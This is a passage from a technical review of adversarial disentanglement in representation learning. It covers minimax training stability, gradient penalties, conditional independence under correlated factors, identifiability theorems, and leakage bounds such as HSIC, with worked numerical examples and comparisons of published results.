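The simplest example has two players with one number each. One adjusts x to lower f(x, y) = xy, and the other adjusts y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. With step size η, simultaneous updates are

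x_new = x − ηy, y_new = y + ηx.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, and by 1.64 after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but never stop it. Each update is at right angles to the line between the solution and the current point. Infinitely small steps would therefore trace a circle, but any finite step along the tangent ends outside it.

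If the players alternate, the second uses the new x, and x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance from the origin stays between 0.98 and 1.03, so the players neither diverge nor converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating steps stay bounded up to a maximum step size, which is 2 in this game. But the two updates can't run in parallel, as *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) points out.

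If the players alternate, the average of their positions over time converges to the solution, and in this game its distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) establishes a rate of this order for bilinear games, in which the objective is linear in each player's variables. Averaging needs no extra gradients, only memory for another copy of the weights. With simultaneous steps, the average diverges too.

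Gidel and colleagues also recommend extrapolation. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. This takes two gradient computations per update, although a variant needs only one because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial step.

The table compares these methods after 100 steps from (1, 0) with η = 0.1. The last row adds a penalty of y²/4 to the second player's loss.

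| Method | Distance after 100 steps | Computation per update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | One gradient per player |
| Alternating steps | 0.98 to 1.03 | The same, but in sequence |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | Two gradients per player |
| Simultaneous steps with penalty | 0.14 | One gradient per player, plus the penalty's |

### A disentangler that chases the encoder

In the xy game, y has no best value unless x is zero, because a larger y (or a more negative one) always scores better. A disentangler's squared error does have a lowest point, which makes its training easier to steady. Take the earlier example with e1 = u and e2 = au + v, and suppose that the encoder can change only a. Dis1 guesses that e2 is w × e1, so its expected error is (a − w)² + 1. Dis1 lowers this error with step size η_D while the encoder raises it with step size η_E:

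w_new = w + 2η_D(a − w), a_new = a + 2η_E(a − w).

Subtracting the first from the second gives the new gap between a and w:

(a − w)_new = [1 + 2(η_E − η_D)] (a − w).

The gap grows if the encoder takes larger steps than Dis1 and shrinks if it takes smaller ones, provided that Dis1's steps are not so large that it overshoots. Here are the results after 20 rounds, starting from a = 1 and w = 0:

| Encoder's step | Dis1's step | Gap | a |
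|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 27.4 | 30.3 |

Stable training is not evidence that the embeddings have separated. Only the first row is stable, and there a has risen slightly, so the embeddings have become more dependent. If w had started at 2, a would have fallen to 0.89 instead. Once Dis1 catches up, its error is 1 for any value of a, so training does not reward the encoder for separating the embeddings.

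Now add Dis2, which guesses that e1 is z × e2. When a is small, the best values of w and z are both about a, and the two disentanglers follow almost the same update rule. If w and z start equal, they stay nearly equal, and the encoder's update becomes approximately

a_new = a + 2η_E(a − 2w).

If the disentanglers keep up with the encoder, w is close to a, and each step removes a fraction 2η_E of the remaining dependence. For small steps, a and w converge to zero only if the disentanglers take larger steps than the encoder. They oscillate as they converge if the ratio of disentangler to encoder step size is between 1 and about 5.8, and converge without oscillating if it is higher.

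These ratios apply only to the linear example, but researchers have generally given the adversary a similar advantage. In his 1992 on-line experiments, Schmidhuber set the predictors' learning rates ten times higher than the encoder's. Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, trained their adversary on three batches for every one used to train the encoder and decoder, because it had to learn a complicated task from changing inputs. The adversary did not necessarily learn three times as fast, because they trained it with plain gradient descent and the encoder with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

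Jaiswal and colleagues made five disentangler updates per encoder update. With Dis1 alone and both step sizes at 0.1, one Dis1 update followed by one encoder update multiplies the gap by 0.96. Three Dis1 updates before the encoder update multiply it by 0.61, and five multiply it by 0.39. Each extra update requires another pass through the disentanglers, plus a pass through the encoder if it uses a new batch. A higher learning rate requires no extra computation, but it can make the disentanglers overshoot.

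A faster adversary helps here because it has a best response to track. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a small generative adversarial network that behaves much like the xy game, but giving its two networks different learning rates did not make it converge. Extra discriminator updates don't help either. With five per generator update, the largest step size that keeps the game bounded is smaller by a factor of √5.

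Updating the encoder with random targets, as Jaiswal and colleagues did, avoids the chase. In the linear example, the encoder then lowers z²a² instead of raising the disentanglers' errors, so small steps can't increase a, however slowly the disentanglers learn. But when a is small, z is about equal to a, so the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to a³. With fully trained disentanglers and an encoder step of 0.01, reducing a from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 35 updates with true targets and 7,500 with random ones.

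### Learning rates and optimisers

In larger games, the gradients near a solution may combine an inward pull, at rate c, with a rotation at rate b. In the simplest case, a simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηc)² + (ηb)². This is below 1 only if

η < 2c/(b² + c²).

The xy game has no inward pull, so no step size makes it converge. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, derive nearly the same step-size limit for gradient reversal when rotation is strong. In their worked example, the inward pull c is 3 and the rotation b is about 99, which gives a limit of about 0.0006, although the paper prints 0.0062.

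Their remedy is a Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to follow a curved path accurately. The version they recommend computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a trial step, then steps along the average of the two. This allows larger steps but can't create an inward pull. In the xy game, the distance would be 1.001 after 100 steps.

Acuna and colleagues tested it on networks that learn from computer-generated images and then classify real photographs. With one existing adversarial method, accuracy peaked at 76.4% after 10,500 iterations, compared with 72.9% after 29,500 with the usual optimiser. Each iteration took less than twice as long, so total training time still fell.

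The xy game was a poor guide to which optimiser would work best on handwritten digits. Extrapolation did worse there than plain gradient descent because it could not train at learning rates above 0.006, and Adam diverged above 0.001. Plain gradient descent was also more stable than gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. These experiments used an adversary that predicts where an image came from, so the best settings for disentanglers may differ.

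### Gradient penalties

Mescheder and colleagues trace the oscillation in their small network to the discriminator's slope. The discriminator still has a slope when the generator reaches the right output, and this slope pushes the generator past that output. A zero-centred gradient penalty adds the squared slope to the discriminator's loss, like the penalty on y in the xy game. They prove that larger networks with this penalty converge if they start close enough to a solution, take small enough steps and meet some further assumptions. In their small example, adding random noise to the data also works and requires almost no computation.

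WGAN-GP, another popular method, pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the generator keeps moving even at the solution. The method doesn't converge in the small example, though Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well in practice.

Starting close to a solution is an important condition. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small networks to generate images of 1,000 distinct types. Training diverged under both losses they tried when the penalty applied only to real images, but was stable under both when it applied to generated images as well. In the failed runs, the discriminator's slope on generated images had exploded, which a penalty on real images did little to prevent.

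A shuffled-pair discriminator also compares two groups of examples, so penalising its slope on both true and shuffled pairs would be sensible. The penalty requires differentiating through the slope, which adds roughly another backward pass through the discriminator.

These results may not carry over to disentanglers. In the linear example, adding penalties of γw²/2 and γz²/2 lowers the best values of w and z to 2a/(2 + γ). The encoder's update then becomes

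a_new = a + 2η_E a(γ − 2)/(γ + 2).

A weak penalty only slows the separation, but with γ above 2 the encoder makes the embeddings more dependent on each other. This happens because the penalty makes Dis1 underestimate how well e1 predicts e2, and the encoder can exploit that error by increasing a.

### Embeddings that grow or become constant

If the disentanglers' errors and the size of the embeddings rise together, the encoder is probably just increasing the scale. R², the share of variance that the disentanglers explain, is a useful check because it doesn't change when the embeddings are rescaled. Normalising the embeddings or restricting their range prevents the growth and takes almost no extra computation, but restricting the range can stall training. Jaiswal and colleagues use the tanh function, whose slope falls from 1 at an output of 0 to 0.02 at 0.99, so a coordinate that close to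 the limit hardly responds to further training.

The opposite failure is an embedding that becomes nearly constant, with a variance close to zero. With true targets, the disentanglers could predict a constant perfectly, so the adversarial loss discourages this. Random targets and shuffled-pair discriminators do not. A few constant coordinates are harmless if the embedding is wider than necessary, but a constant e2 makes the separation meaningless. Training a decoder to reconstruct the input counteracts this, but adds a network that may be as large as the encoder.

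An embedding can also vary without containing anything about the input. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for its system, AdverISF, which learns from small datasets. AdverISF has a task embedding and a noise embedding, both partly random, and a shuffled-pair discriminator to keep them independent. A purely random noise embedding would meet the independence requirement without helping to remove noise from the task embedding.

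To prevent this, a second predictor uses both embeddings to predict the target. This takes less computation than decoding an image, but it makes the noise embedding more likely to retain information about the target. A second layer is then meant to recover that information in another task embedding. One can test for pure noise by encoding the same input twice and checking whether the two noise embeddings are more alike than those of different inputs.

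### When one embedding takes everything

The encoder may also store the whole input in e1 and leave e2 unused. To discourage this, the original method applies dropout to the decoder's copy of e1. If giving the decoder the e2 of a different photograph makes the reconstruction no worse, the decoder isn't using e2.

Hadad and colleagues avoid the problem by training in two steps:

1. Train the task encoder and a classifier to predict the labels, then freeze the task encoder.
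2. Train a second encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the input from both embeddings, while an adversary tries to predict the label from the second embedding.

The task encoder can't learn to encode more information in the second step because its weights no longer change. Its outputs can also be computed once and stored, which saves some of the computation needed to train twice.

On test images, a classifier using the second embedding recognised handwritten digits with 13% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. It identified the people in the Yale photographs with 3.7% accuracy, compared with 3.6% by chance. The second embedding therefore contained little label information that this classifier could find.

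But the second step can't remove nuisance information from the frozen task embedding. In a test on simulated share prices, the task embedding was meant to describe the whole market, not individual shares. A simple classifier still used two numbers computed from it to sort the shares into four groups by their sensitivity to the market, and got 33% right, compared with about 25% by chance.

Ning and colleagues compared joint training of both AdverISF layers with a two-stage version that trains the first layer, freezes it and then trains the second. The table shows some of the R² values on test data, averaged over ten runs.

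| Prediction task | Training data | Joint | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 30 examples | 0.496 | 0.526 |
| Concrete strength | 500 examples | 0.815 | 0.829 |
| Synthetic data | 10% | 0.179 | 0.251 |
| Synthetic data | 70% | 0.355 | 0.565 |
| Household energy use | 20% | 0.501 | 0.416 |
| Strength of new cement mixes | 42 examples | 0.897 | 0.882 |

Two-stage training did better than joint training in 9 of 14 comparisons across all the training sizes for concrete, synthetic data and CIFAR-10 images. But it made twice as many passes through the concrete and CIFAR-10 data, and the two methods used different loss weights. The concrete results also come from only nine test mixes. On household energy use, where both methods made 16,000 passes, joint training did better when trained on 20% of the data.

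Ning and colleagues say that two-stage training is more stable when data are very scarce, but in their main results the two versions varied about equally between runs. With 30 concrete examples, the standard deviation was 0.02 for both. With 10% of the synthetic data, it was 0.06 for joint training and 0.07 for two-stage training. The comparison also measures only prediction, so it can't show which version separates the embeddings better.

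### When the adversary's weight is too high

If the adversarial loss outweighs the task loss, the encoder can defeat the adversary by making the task embedding nearly constant. The predictor then has nothing to learn from, so its gradients can't restore the missing information. The adversary performs at chance, which looks like success, but the predictor also performs at chance. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment task, the predictor stayed at chance both with their largest adversarial weight and with ten adversaries.

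Ning and colleagues tested weights from 0.001 to 10 on their synthetic data. Performance was best and most stable between 0.001 and 0.1, fell sharply above 1, and collapsed at 10. They recommend a weight of at most 0.1, yet their main experiments used 1.0 to 1.3, about where performance began to fall.

Lowering the weight takes no extra computation, but finding a good value does. Testing five weights with ten random starts each takes 50 training runs. Stopping a run early when task accuracy is still at chance saves some of that computation, but a slow start doesn't always mean failure, as Elazar and Goldberg's run with five adversaries showed.

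## When is independence between the two embeddings the wrong goal?

Even if training were perfectly stable and the adversaries detected every form of dependence, bringing the mutual information between e1 and e2 to zero might not give us the embeddings we want. If identity and lighting are correlated in the data, two embeddings that describe them accurately can't be independent. Even when they aren't correlated, many pairs of independent embeddings still mix the two.

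### What correlated factors cost

In the 100 photographs of Ana and Ben, where the lamp is on the left in 80% of Ana's pictures and on the right in 80% of Ben's, person and lamp position share 0.278 bits. Group and sentiment share as much in the unbalanced tweets. Suppose that e1 identifies the person and e2 gives the lamp's position. Processing an embedding can't add information to it, so

I(e1; e2) ≥ I(person; lamp) = 0.278 bits.

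*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that whenever two attributes are dependent and their embeddings are independent, at least one embedding must lack some information about its own attribute. This holds even when the training data have labels for both attributes.

Making the embeddings independent can remove more information than the attributes share. If e1 identifies the person perfectly, e2 has to be independent of the person, so guesses of the lamp's position from e2 are wrong at least 30% of the time, as in the earlier example with savings and age. Guesses from the person's name alone would be wrong only 20% of the time. At best, e2 can reveal the lamp's position in 40% of the photographs and nothing about it in the rest. It then holds 0.4 bits about the lamp instead of a possible 1, a loss of 0.6 bits, although the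 person and the lamp share only 0.278 bits.

The encoder could also make the embeddings independent by having e2 record whether the lamp is on the person's usual side, which is left for Ana and right for Ben. The lamp is on the usual side in 80% of each person's photographs, so e2 is independent of the person. Together, e1 and e2 determine the lamp's position exactly, but e2 alone gives no information about it, because the lamp is on the usual side in 80% of the pictures lit from the left and 80% of those lit from the right.

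In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for models that generate data from independent latent codes. If the true factors are dependent, such a model can match the data only if its codes mix the factors. A model with separate, independent codes for person and lamp would show Ana lit from the right in 25% of its pictures instead of 10%. Using the "usual side" code gives the correct frequencies.

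Träuble and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments on 4,260 models. In one set of simple 3D scenes, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. Of the 180 models trained on these scenes, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two of its coordinates. The researchers argue that we often want separate codes anyway, because a correlation in the training data may not hold elsewhere.

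### Independence within groups

Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, under which e1 and e2 may depend on each other only as far as their attributes do. Among photographs of Ana alone, e1 should not help to predict e2. The same should hold among photographs of Ben, among those lit from the left and among those lit from the right. In symbols,

I(e1; e2 | person) = 0 and I(e1; e2 | lamp) = 0.

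The table compares four pairs of embeddings for Ana and Ben, with all quantities in bits.

| e1 contains | e2 contains | I(e1; e2) | Given the person | Given the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Lamp | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Person and lamp | Lamp | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Person | Person and lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Person | Usual side or not | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

Ordinary independence favours the "usual side" code. Of these four pairs, only the accurate one in the first row meets both conditional requirements.

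Funke and colleagues train the encoder with a shuffled-pair discriminator but shuffle only within groups. They match Ana's e1 vectors with e2 vectors from other photographs of Ana, do the same for Ben, and repeat this for each lamp position. The discriminator also receives the value that the group shares. Within Ana's group, true and shuffled pairs show the same person, so the correlation between person and lamp can't help the discriminator tell them apart.

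The original disentanglers have labels only for the target. Grouping by person would still let an adversary find the lamp's position in e1 without penalising the correlation. But as the third and fourth rows show, it would not keep information about the person out of e2.

Funke and colleagues first solved a small regression problem exactly. The problem has two normally distributed sources with a correlation of 0.8, and a noisy measurement of each. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match 0.1.) Each embedding has to estimate its own source, and the table shows how much of the sources' variance the estimates explain.

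| Requirement | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With no independence requirement, the best estimate of each source adds 0.14 times the other source's measurement. This compensates for some of the noise while the sources are correlated, but makes the estimate worse when they aren't. Requiring independence makes each estimate subtract 0.46 times the other measurement to cancel the correlation. Requiring conditional independence instead makes each estimate use only its own source's measurement, so a change in the correlation has no effect.

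They then selected CelebA photographs in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The correlation was again 0.8, compared with 0.6 for Ana and Ben. The table gives the share of wrong predictions on new photographs with the same correlation.

| Group | No requirement | Independence | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women not smiling (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
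| Men smiling (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Women smiling (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Men not smiling (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

If all four groups were equally common, the average error would be about 23% with no requirement, 22% with independence and 16% with conditional independence. So independence mostly moved errors from the rare groups to the common ones. Conditional independence lowered the average, but the network still made more than twice as many errors on the rare groups as on the common ones.

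The method works only for attributes with separate categories, and the computation grows with the number of attributes and values. It also needs labels, although Funke and colleagues found that it kept its advantage under changed correlations with as few as 5% of them. Someone has to know in advance which correlations the network should ignore.

### Correlations inside a group

Grouping by attribute can fail in the same way as ordinary independence if a group contains subgroups. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises activities from motion sensors. "Walking" includes both strolling and walking briskly, and some users rarely walk briskly, so walking style is correlated with the user even within that activity. Making the embeddings independent given the activity therefore removes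 information about either the style or the user. If it removes the style, the network may confuse brisk walking with running.

Hu and Chen tested this by classifying coloured digits as even or odd. Individual digits were correlated with colours in training, and the test set reversed the correlations. Accuracy was 79.2% with ordinary training, 56.9% with independence enforced and 58.5% with Funke and colleagues' method, so grouping by attribute, as that method does, prevented almost none of the loss.

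Their own method finds subgroups by clustering the e1 vectors during training, and requires independence only within each cluster. It reached 85.2%. A simpler version that clustered once before this training, using the correct number of clusters, scored 79.0%, no better than ordinary training, so finding the right subgroups is evidently hard in itself.

*CAD-VAE*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), instead adds an embedding for whatever the target and a sensitive attribute share. The other two embeddings then need to be independent only given the shared one. But the encoder trains against classifiers that don't see the shared embedding, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this minimises only a lower bound on part of their objective. The training therefore doesn't guarantee conditional independence.

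### When the loss is intentional

For biasing factors such as age, Jaiswal and colleagues train the encoder to make e1 independent of the factor even though the factor is correlated with the target, and they accept the loss of accuracy. They say that all fair representation learning methods lead to the same win-lose equilibrium, but whether they do depends on what fairness requires.

Suppose again that 80% of older people and 20% of younger people have large savings, and that e1 contains a person's savings and nothing else. Within each savings group, e1 gives no information about age, so it is conditionally independent of age given the target. It also predicts the target perfectly. But e1 predicts age with 80% accuracy across the two groups, so training against an age discriminator would push the encoder to change e1.

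The choice between full and conditional independence depends on whether the correlation is legitimate, which no probe of the embeddings can determine. If the labels were credit ratings that reflected past discrimination, conditional independence would preserve that discrimination. But full independence would needlessly discard information if the difference between the groups were real and relevant to the decision.

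### Independent embeddings that mix the factors

Now suppose that the factors are independent. Let u stand for identity and v for lighting, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the encoder output

e1 = (u + v)/√2 and e2 = (u − v)/√2.

The covariance of e1 and e2 is (Var(u) − Var(v))/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the embeddings have zero mutual information and even a perfect adversary can't use one to predict the other. Yet each embedding is half identity and half lighting. A linear probe on e1 could explain 50% of the variance of v, which means e1 carries 0.5 bits of information about the lighting.

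The example works because the joint distribution of u and v is round, so rotating it by any angle leaves it unchanged. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions mix all the factors while leaving their joint distribution the same. One such function converts each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the result and converts it back.

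A model that generates pictures from the original factors can produce exactly the same pictures as one that generates them from the mixed factors, so a method given only the pictures can't identify which set of factors is the true one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning to separate factors without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start. This fits the theorem, because when many solutions satisfy an objective, the one that training reaches depends partly on chance.

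### What the label, the decoder and the noise add

The theorem covers learning without labels, whereas an adversarial disentangler also has a target label, a decoder and dropout on e1. Suppose the target is whether u is positive. The table shows five pairs of embeddings, where |u| is the absolute value of u. The last column gives the lowest squared error the decoder can reach for u and v together when dropout erases e1 completely.

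| e1 | e2 | Accuracy on the target from e1 | Error without e1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u + v)/√2 | (u − v)/√2 | 75% | 1 |
| Signs of u and v | \|u\| and \|v\| | 100% | 2 |
| Sign of u | \|u\| and v × sign(u) | 100% | 2 |
| Sign of u | \|u\| and v | 100% | 1 |
| u | v | 100% | 1 |

In every row, e1 and e2 are independent, so the disentanglers can't distinguish between these solutions. The decoder alone can't either, because each pair determines u and v exactly. The decoder only prevents the encoder from discarding information.

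The label rules out the rotated pair in the first row but allows the second and third. In the second row, e1 also holds the sign of v, which is unrelated to the target. In the third, e2 describes v only in relation to u, much like the "usual side" code. The noise penalizes both, because the decoder makes a larger error when it loses e1. This penalty can be weak, since the encoder can protect information in e1 by storing copies and the reconstruction loss usually has a small weight.

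The last two rows have the same error, so these losses don't determine whether |u| belongs in e1 or e2, even though |u| is irrelevant to the target. They also don't determine how information is arranged within e2. If e2 holds both lighting and background, the encoder can mix the two in every coordinate, and a flexible decoder will reconstruct the picture just as well as if they were separate. This is harmless if we only want to keep them out of e1, but it is a problem if we want to change the lighting without changing the background.

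When the factors are correlated, the noise and the disentanglers can push the encoder towards different codes for e2. In the Ana and Ben example, the noise pushes it to store the lamp's actual position in e2, because the decoder can then recover the position without e1. The disentanglers push it to store the "usual side" code instead, because that code is independent of the person.

### Assumptions that identify the factors

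Later work has found assumptions that rule out the mixed solutions. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions. In a photograph, for example, multiplying each pixel's change under a slight shift in lighting by its change under a slight shift in pose gives products that sum to zero. Under this and some technical conditions, they prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one of them is normally distributed, meaning that the data determine the factors except for their order and the scale on which each is measured. The result does not rule out rotated mixtures of two normal factors.

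They also prove that dependent factors are identifiable if each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur. They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field, which we can describe by its distances along the two sides or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. In either description, changing one coordinate moves the ball perpendicular to the way changing the other does, but on a rectangular field only the first pair allows every combination of values.

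Simon and colleagues also tested whether independence is sufficient in practice. They took a standard generative model that favours both independent codes and perpendicular effects, and removed the preference for perpendicular effects. On simple 3D scenes, its average disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, even though the model still favoured independent codes. Their theorems are compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result, which allows for assumptions of this kind, although they present the theorems as a challenge to it. The original disentanglers don't constrain the decoder in this way, so the new guarantees don't extend to them.

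Even these assumptions can't separate factors that never vary separately. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes correlated factors from factors tied by an exact rule. Correlated factors can each still vary, but an exact rule reduces the number that can vary freely. If Ana always had the lamp on her left and Ben always had it on his right, person and lamp position would be a single factor in the data.

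In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove results for groups of coordinates, which are closer to the case of two embedding vectors. They define factors by how each one acts on the data, so the factors may be statistically dependent. Their simplest condition is that different factors affect different pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets of affected pixels overlap, as long as neither contains the other. Identity and lighting would fail both conditions in most photographs of faces, because changing the lighting affects nearly every pixel that changing the person does.

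## Do methods without a cross-predicting adversary leak less?

An adversary measures only a lower bound on the remaining information, for any kind of independence, and the encoder can learn to retain information that the adversary fails to detect. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that put an upper bound on leakage or need no adversary. Most of these methods hide a factor whose labels are known, so their results apply only indirectly to disentanglers.

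### An upper bound on leakage

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound on the information that an embedding e contains about a labelled nuisance factor z. The encoder computes e from the input x alone, perhaps adding random noise. We can split the information that e has about x and z together in two ways:

I(e; x) + I(e; z | x) = I(e; z) + I(e; x | z).

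Once we know x, the embedding tells us nothing more about z, because the encoder never received z. The second term is therefore zero, and

I(e; z) = I(e; x) − I(e; x | z) = I(e; x) − H(x | z) + H(x | e, z).

The last term is the uncertainty about the input that remains when we know both the embedding and the nuisance factor. We can't compute it, but we can train a decoder to reconstruct x from e and z. If the decoder gives x the probability q(x | e, z), its expected loss L_dec = −E[log q(x | e, z)] is at least H(x | e, z), so

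I(e; z) ≤ I(e; x) − H(x | z) + L_dec.

Unlike a poor adversary, which makes leakage look smaller than it is, a poor decoder makes it look larger. The encoder and decoder also both lower the bound, so there is no minimax game. Because the decoder receives z directly, the encoder can drop z from the embedding without worsening the reconstruction, and doing so lowers I(e; x).

Suppose each of the 100 photographs of Ana and Ben shows only a person and a lamp position. Let z be the lamp position and let e identify the person. Then I(e; x) is 1 bit and H(x | z) is 0.72 bits. A perfect decoder has zero loss, so the bound is 0.28 bits, which is exactly the information that the person and the lamp position share. If the decoder gives the right photograph a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits and the bound rises to 0.43 bits, although the embedding hasn't changed.

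The bound is loosest when the decoder is poor, as it usually is for detailed images. Moyer and colleagues loosen it further by replacing I(e; x), which depends on the distribution of e over all inputs, with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy embeddings of pairs of inputs. Suppose the encoder places two equally common inputs at −3 and 3 with noise of variance 1. The embedding can carry at most 0.69 nats about which input it came from, but the pairwise average is 9 nats. H(x | z) is also unknown for real data. It is constant, so it doesn't affect training, but we can't calculate the bound without it. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that little has leaked.

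### How the bound fared against probes

Moyer and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and German records, using new probes with zero to three hidden layers. They compared it with Xie and colleagues' adversary and with the variational fair autoencoder, which penalises differences between the groups' embedding distributions.

| Dataset and hidden factor | Method | Probe accuracy | Target accuracy |
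|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | Always the larger group | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Adult, gender | Variational fair autoencoder | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Adult, gender | Xie and colleagues' adversary | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Adult, gender | Upper bound | 0.776 | 0.842 |
| German, age | Always the larger group | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| German, age | Variational fair autoencoder | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| German, age | Xie and colleagues' adversary | 0.811 | 0.695 |
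| German, age | Upper bound | 0.698 | 0.710 |

On the Adult dataset, the new method roughly halved the probe's accuracy advantage over always guessing the larger group, without lowering target accuracy. It also leaked the least under all four probes. But the remaining advantage of 10 points is still a substantial leak. The German dataset is too small to show clear differences between the methods.

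This comparison may understate how well adversarial training can work. Moyer and colleagues couldn't reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and found that the encoder and adversary got stuck in local minima. The training adversary predicted the hidden factor poorly while a new one predicted it easily, as Elazar and Goldberg also found with tweets. Moyer and colleagues say they may have accidentally built a stronger probe, and that adversarial training would match their method if the adversary were optimal.

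Jaiswal and colleagues' extended system, which has two disentanglers and a label adversary, reduced a two-layer probe's accuracy to 0.67 on Adult. They call the hidden factor age, but Moyer and colleagues point out that some papers label it age when the data preparation they cite specifies gender. The larger group's share is also about 0.67 in both experiments, so the hidden factor was probably the same. If so, a system with adversaries beat the upper-bound method on this dataset, although the probes and training settings differed.

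*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus, 2018) compared an adversary with plain compression on handwritten digits. The embedding was supposed to describe the handwriting style but not which digit was written. A classifier identified the digit from the embedding with 97.1% accuracy when the decoder had no digit label, 84.1% when the decoder received the label, and 75.1% when the encoder received it too. In theory, both ways of supplying the label should have removed the digit from the embedding completely.

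Adding an adversary brought the accuracy close to the chance level of 10%. A heavier compression penalty of the kind Esser and colleagues used did the same, but it made the model worse at describing the data and produced blurrier digits. However, Wang and colleagues measured leakage with a network that trained alongside the encoder. For the compressed version, this network sent no gradients back to the encoder, so it worked as a probe. For the adversarial version, the network was the adversary itself, so its low accuracy could mean that the encoder had learned to defeat it while still leaking information.

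### Covariance and orthogonality penalties

Two embeddings can also be separated without labels by penalising their cross-covariance matrix,

C = E[(e2 − m2)(e1 − m1)ᵀ],

where m1 and m2 are the means. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of C, which takes one matrix product per batch and no extra network.

The best linear guess of e2 from e1 is m2 + C Σ1⁻¹(e1 − m1), where Σ1 is the covariance matrix of e1. This guess is constant exactly when C is zero. A covariance penalty therefore pushes toward the same result as two perfectly trained linear disentanglers and detects no dependence that they would miss. In the earlier example with e2 = e1², the covariance is E[e1³] = 0, so the penalty is zero, although a non-linear Dis1 would predict e2 exactly.

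Orthogonality penalties are less reliable still. They push the dot product e1 · e2 towards zero for each input, but two vectors at right angles can still determine each other, as can happen with Cheng and colleagues' projection and residual. Independent embeddings can also have a nonzero dot product, and the penalty will then distort them for no benefit. For example, if each embedding is a single number that varies independently around 1, their product averages 1. Subtracting the means first makes the average product zero, but individual products will still differ from zero.

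### Kernel measures

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the covariance test to non-linear relations. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are, such as exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between them and w is a width that we choose. For a batch of n photographs, it works like this:

1. Score the similarity of every pair of photographs using e1, which gives an n × n table K.
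2. Do the same using e2, which gives a table L.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the matching entries and average the n² products.

The result is large if photographs with similar e1 vectors also tend to have similar e2 vectors. Akbari and colleagues describe the same quantity as a search for correlated smooth functions of the two variables. With suitable kernels, including the one above, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. HSIC has no weights to train, so the encoder can't lower it by changing faster than an adversary learns.

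HSIC can also detect the four-point dependence that both disentanglers miss, in which (e1, e2) is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With w = 1, HSIC is 0.0079, about 14% of the value for e1 compared with itself. With w = 10, it is only 0.001% of the corresponding value, because a wide kernel responds almost only to linear relations. A small HSIC is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the kernel width is sensible.

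Another limit, according to Akbari and colleagues, is that HSIC combines many forms of dependence into one number, so when they also use it to preserve useful information, training may keep the strong forms and discard the weak ones. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note that HSIC is zero when mutual information is zero, but that maximizing one does not generally maximize the other. HSIC is therefore safer as a penalty on leakage than as a measure of what an embedding preserves.

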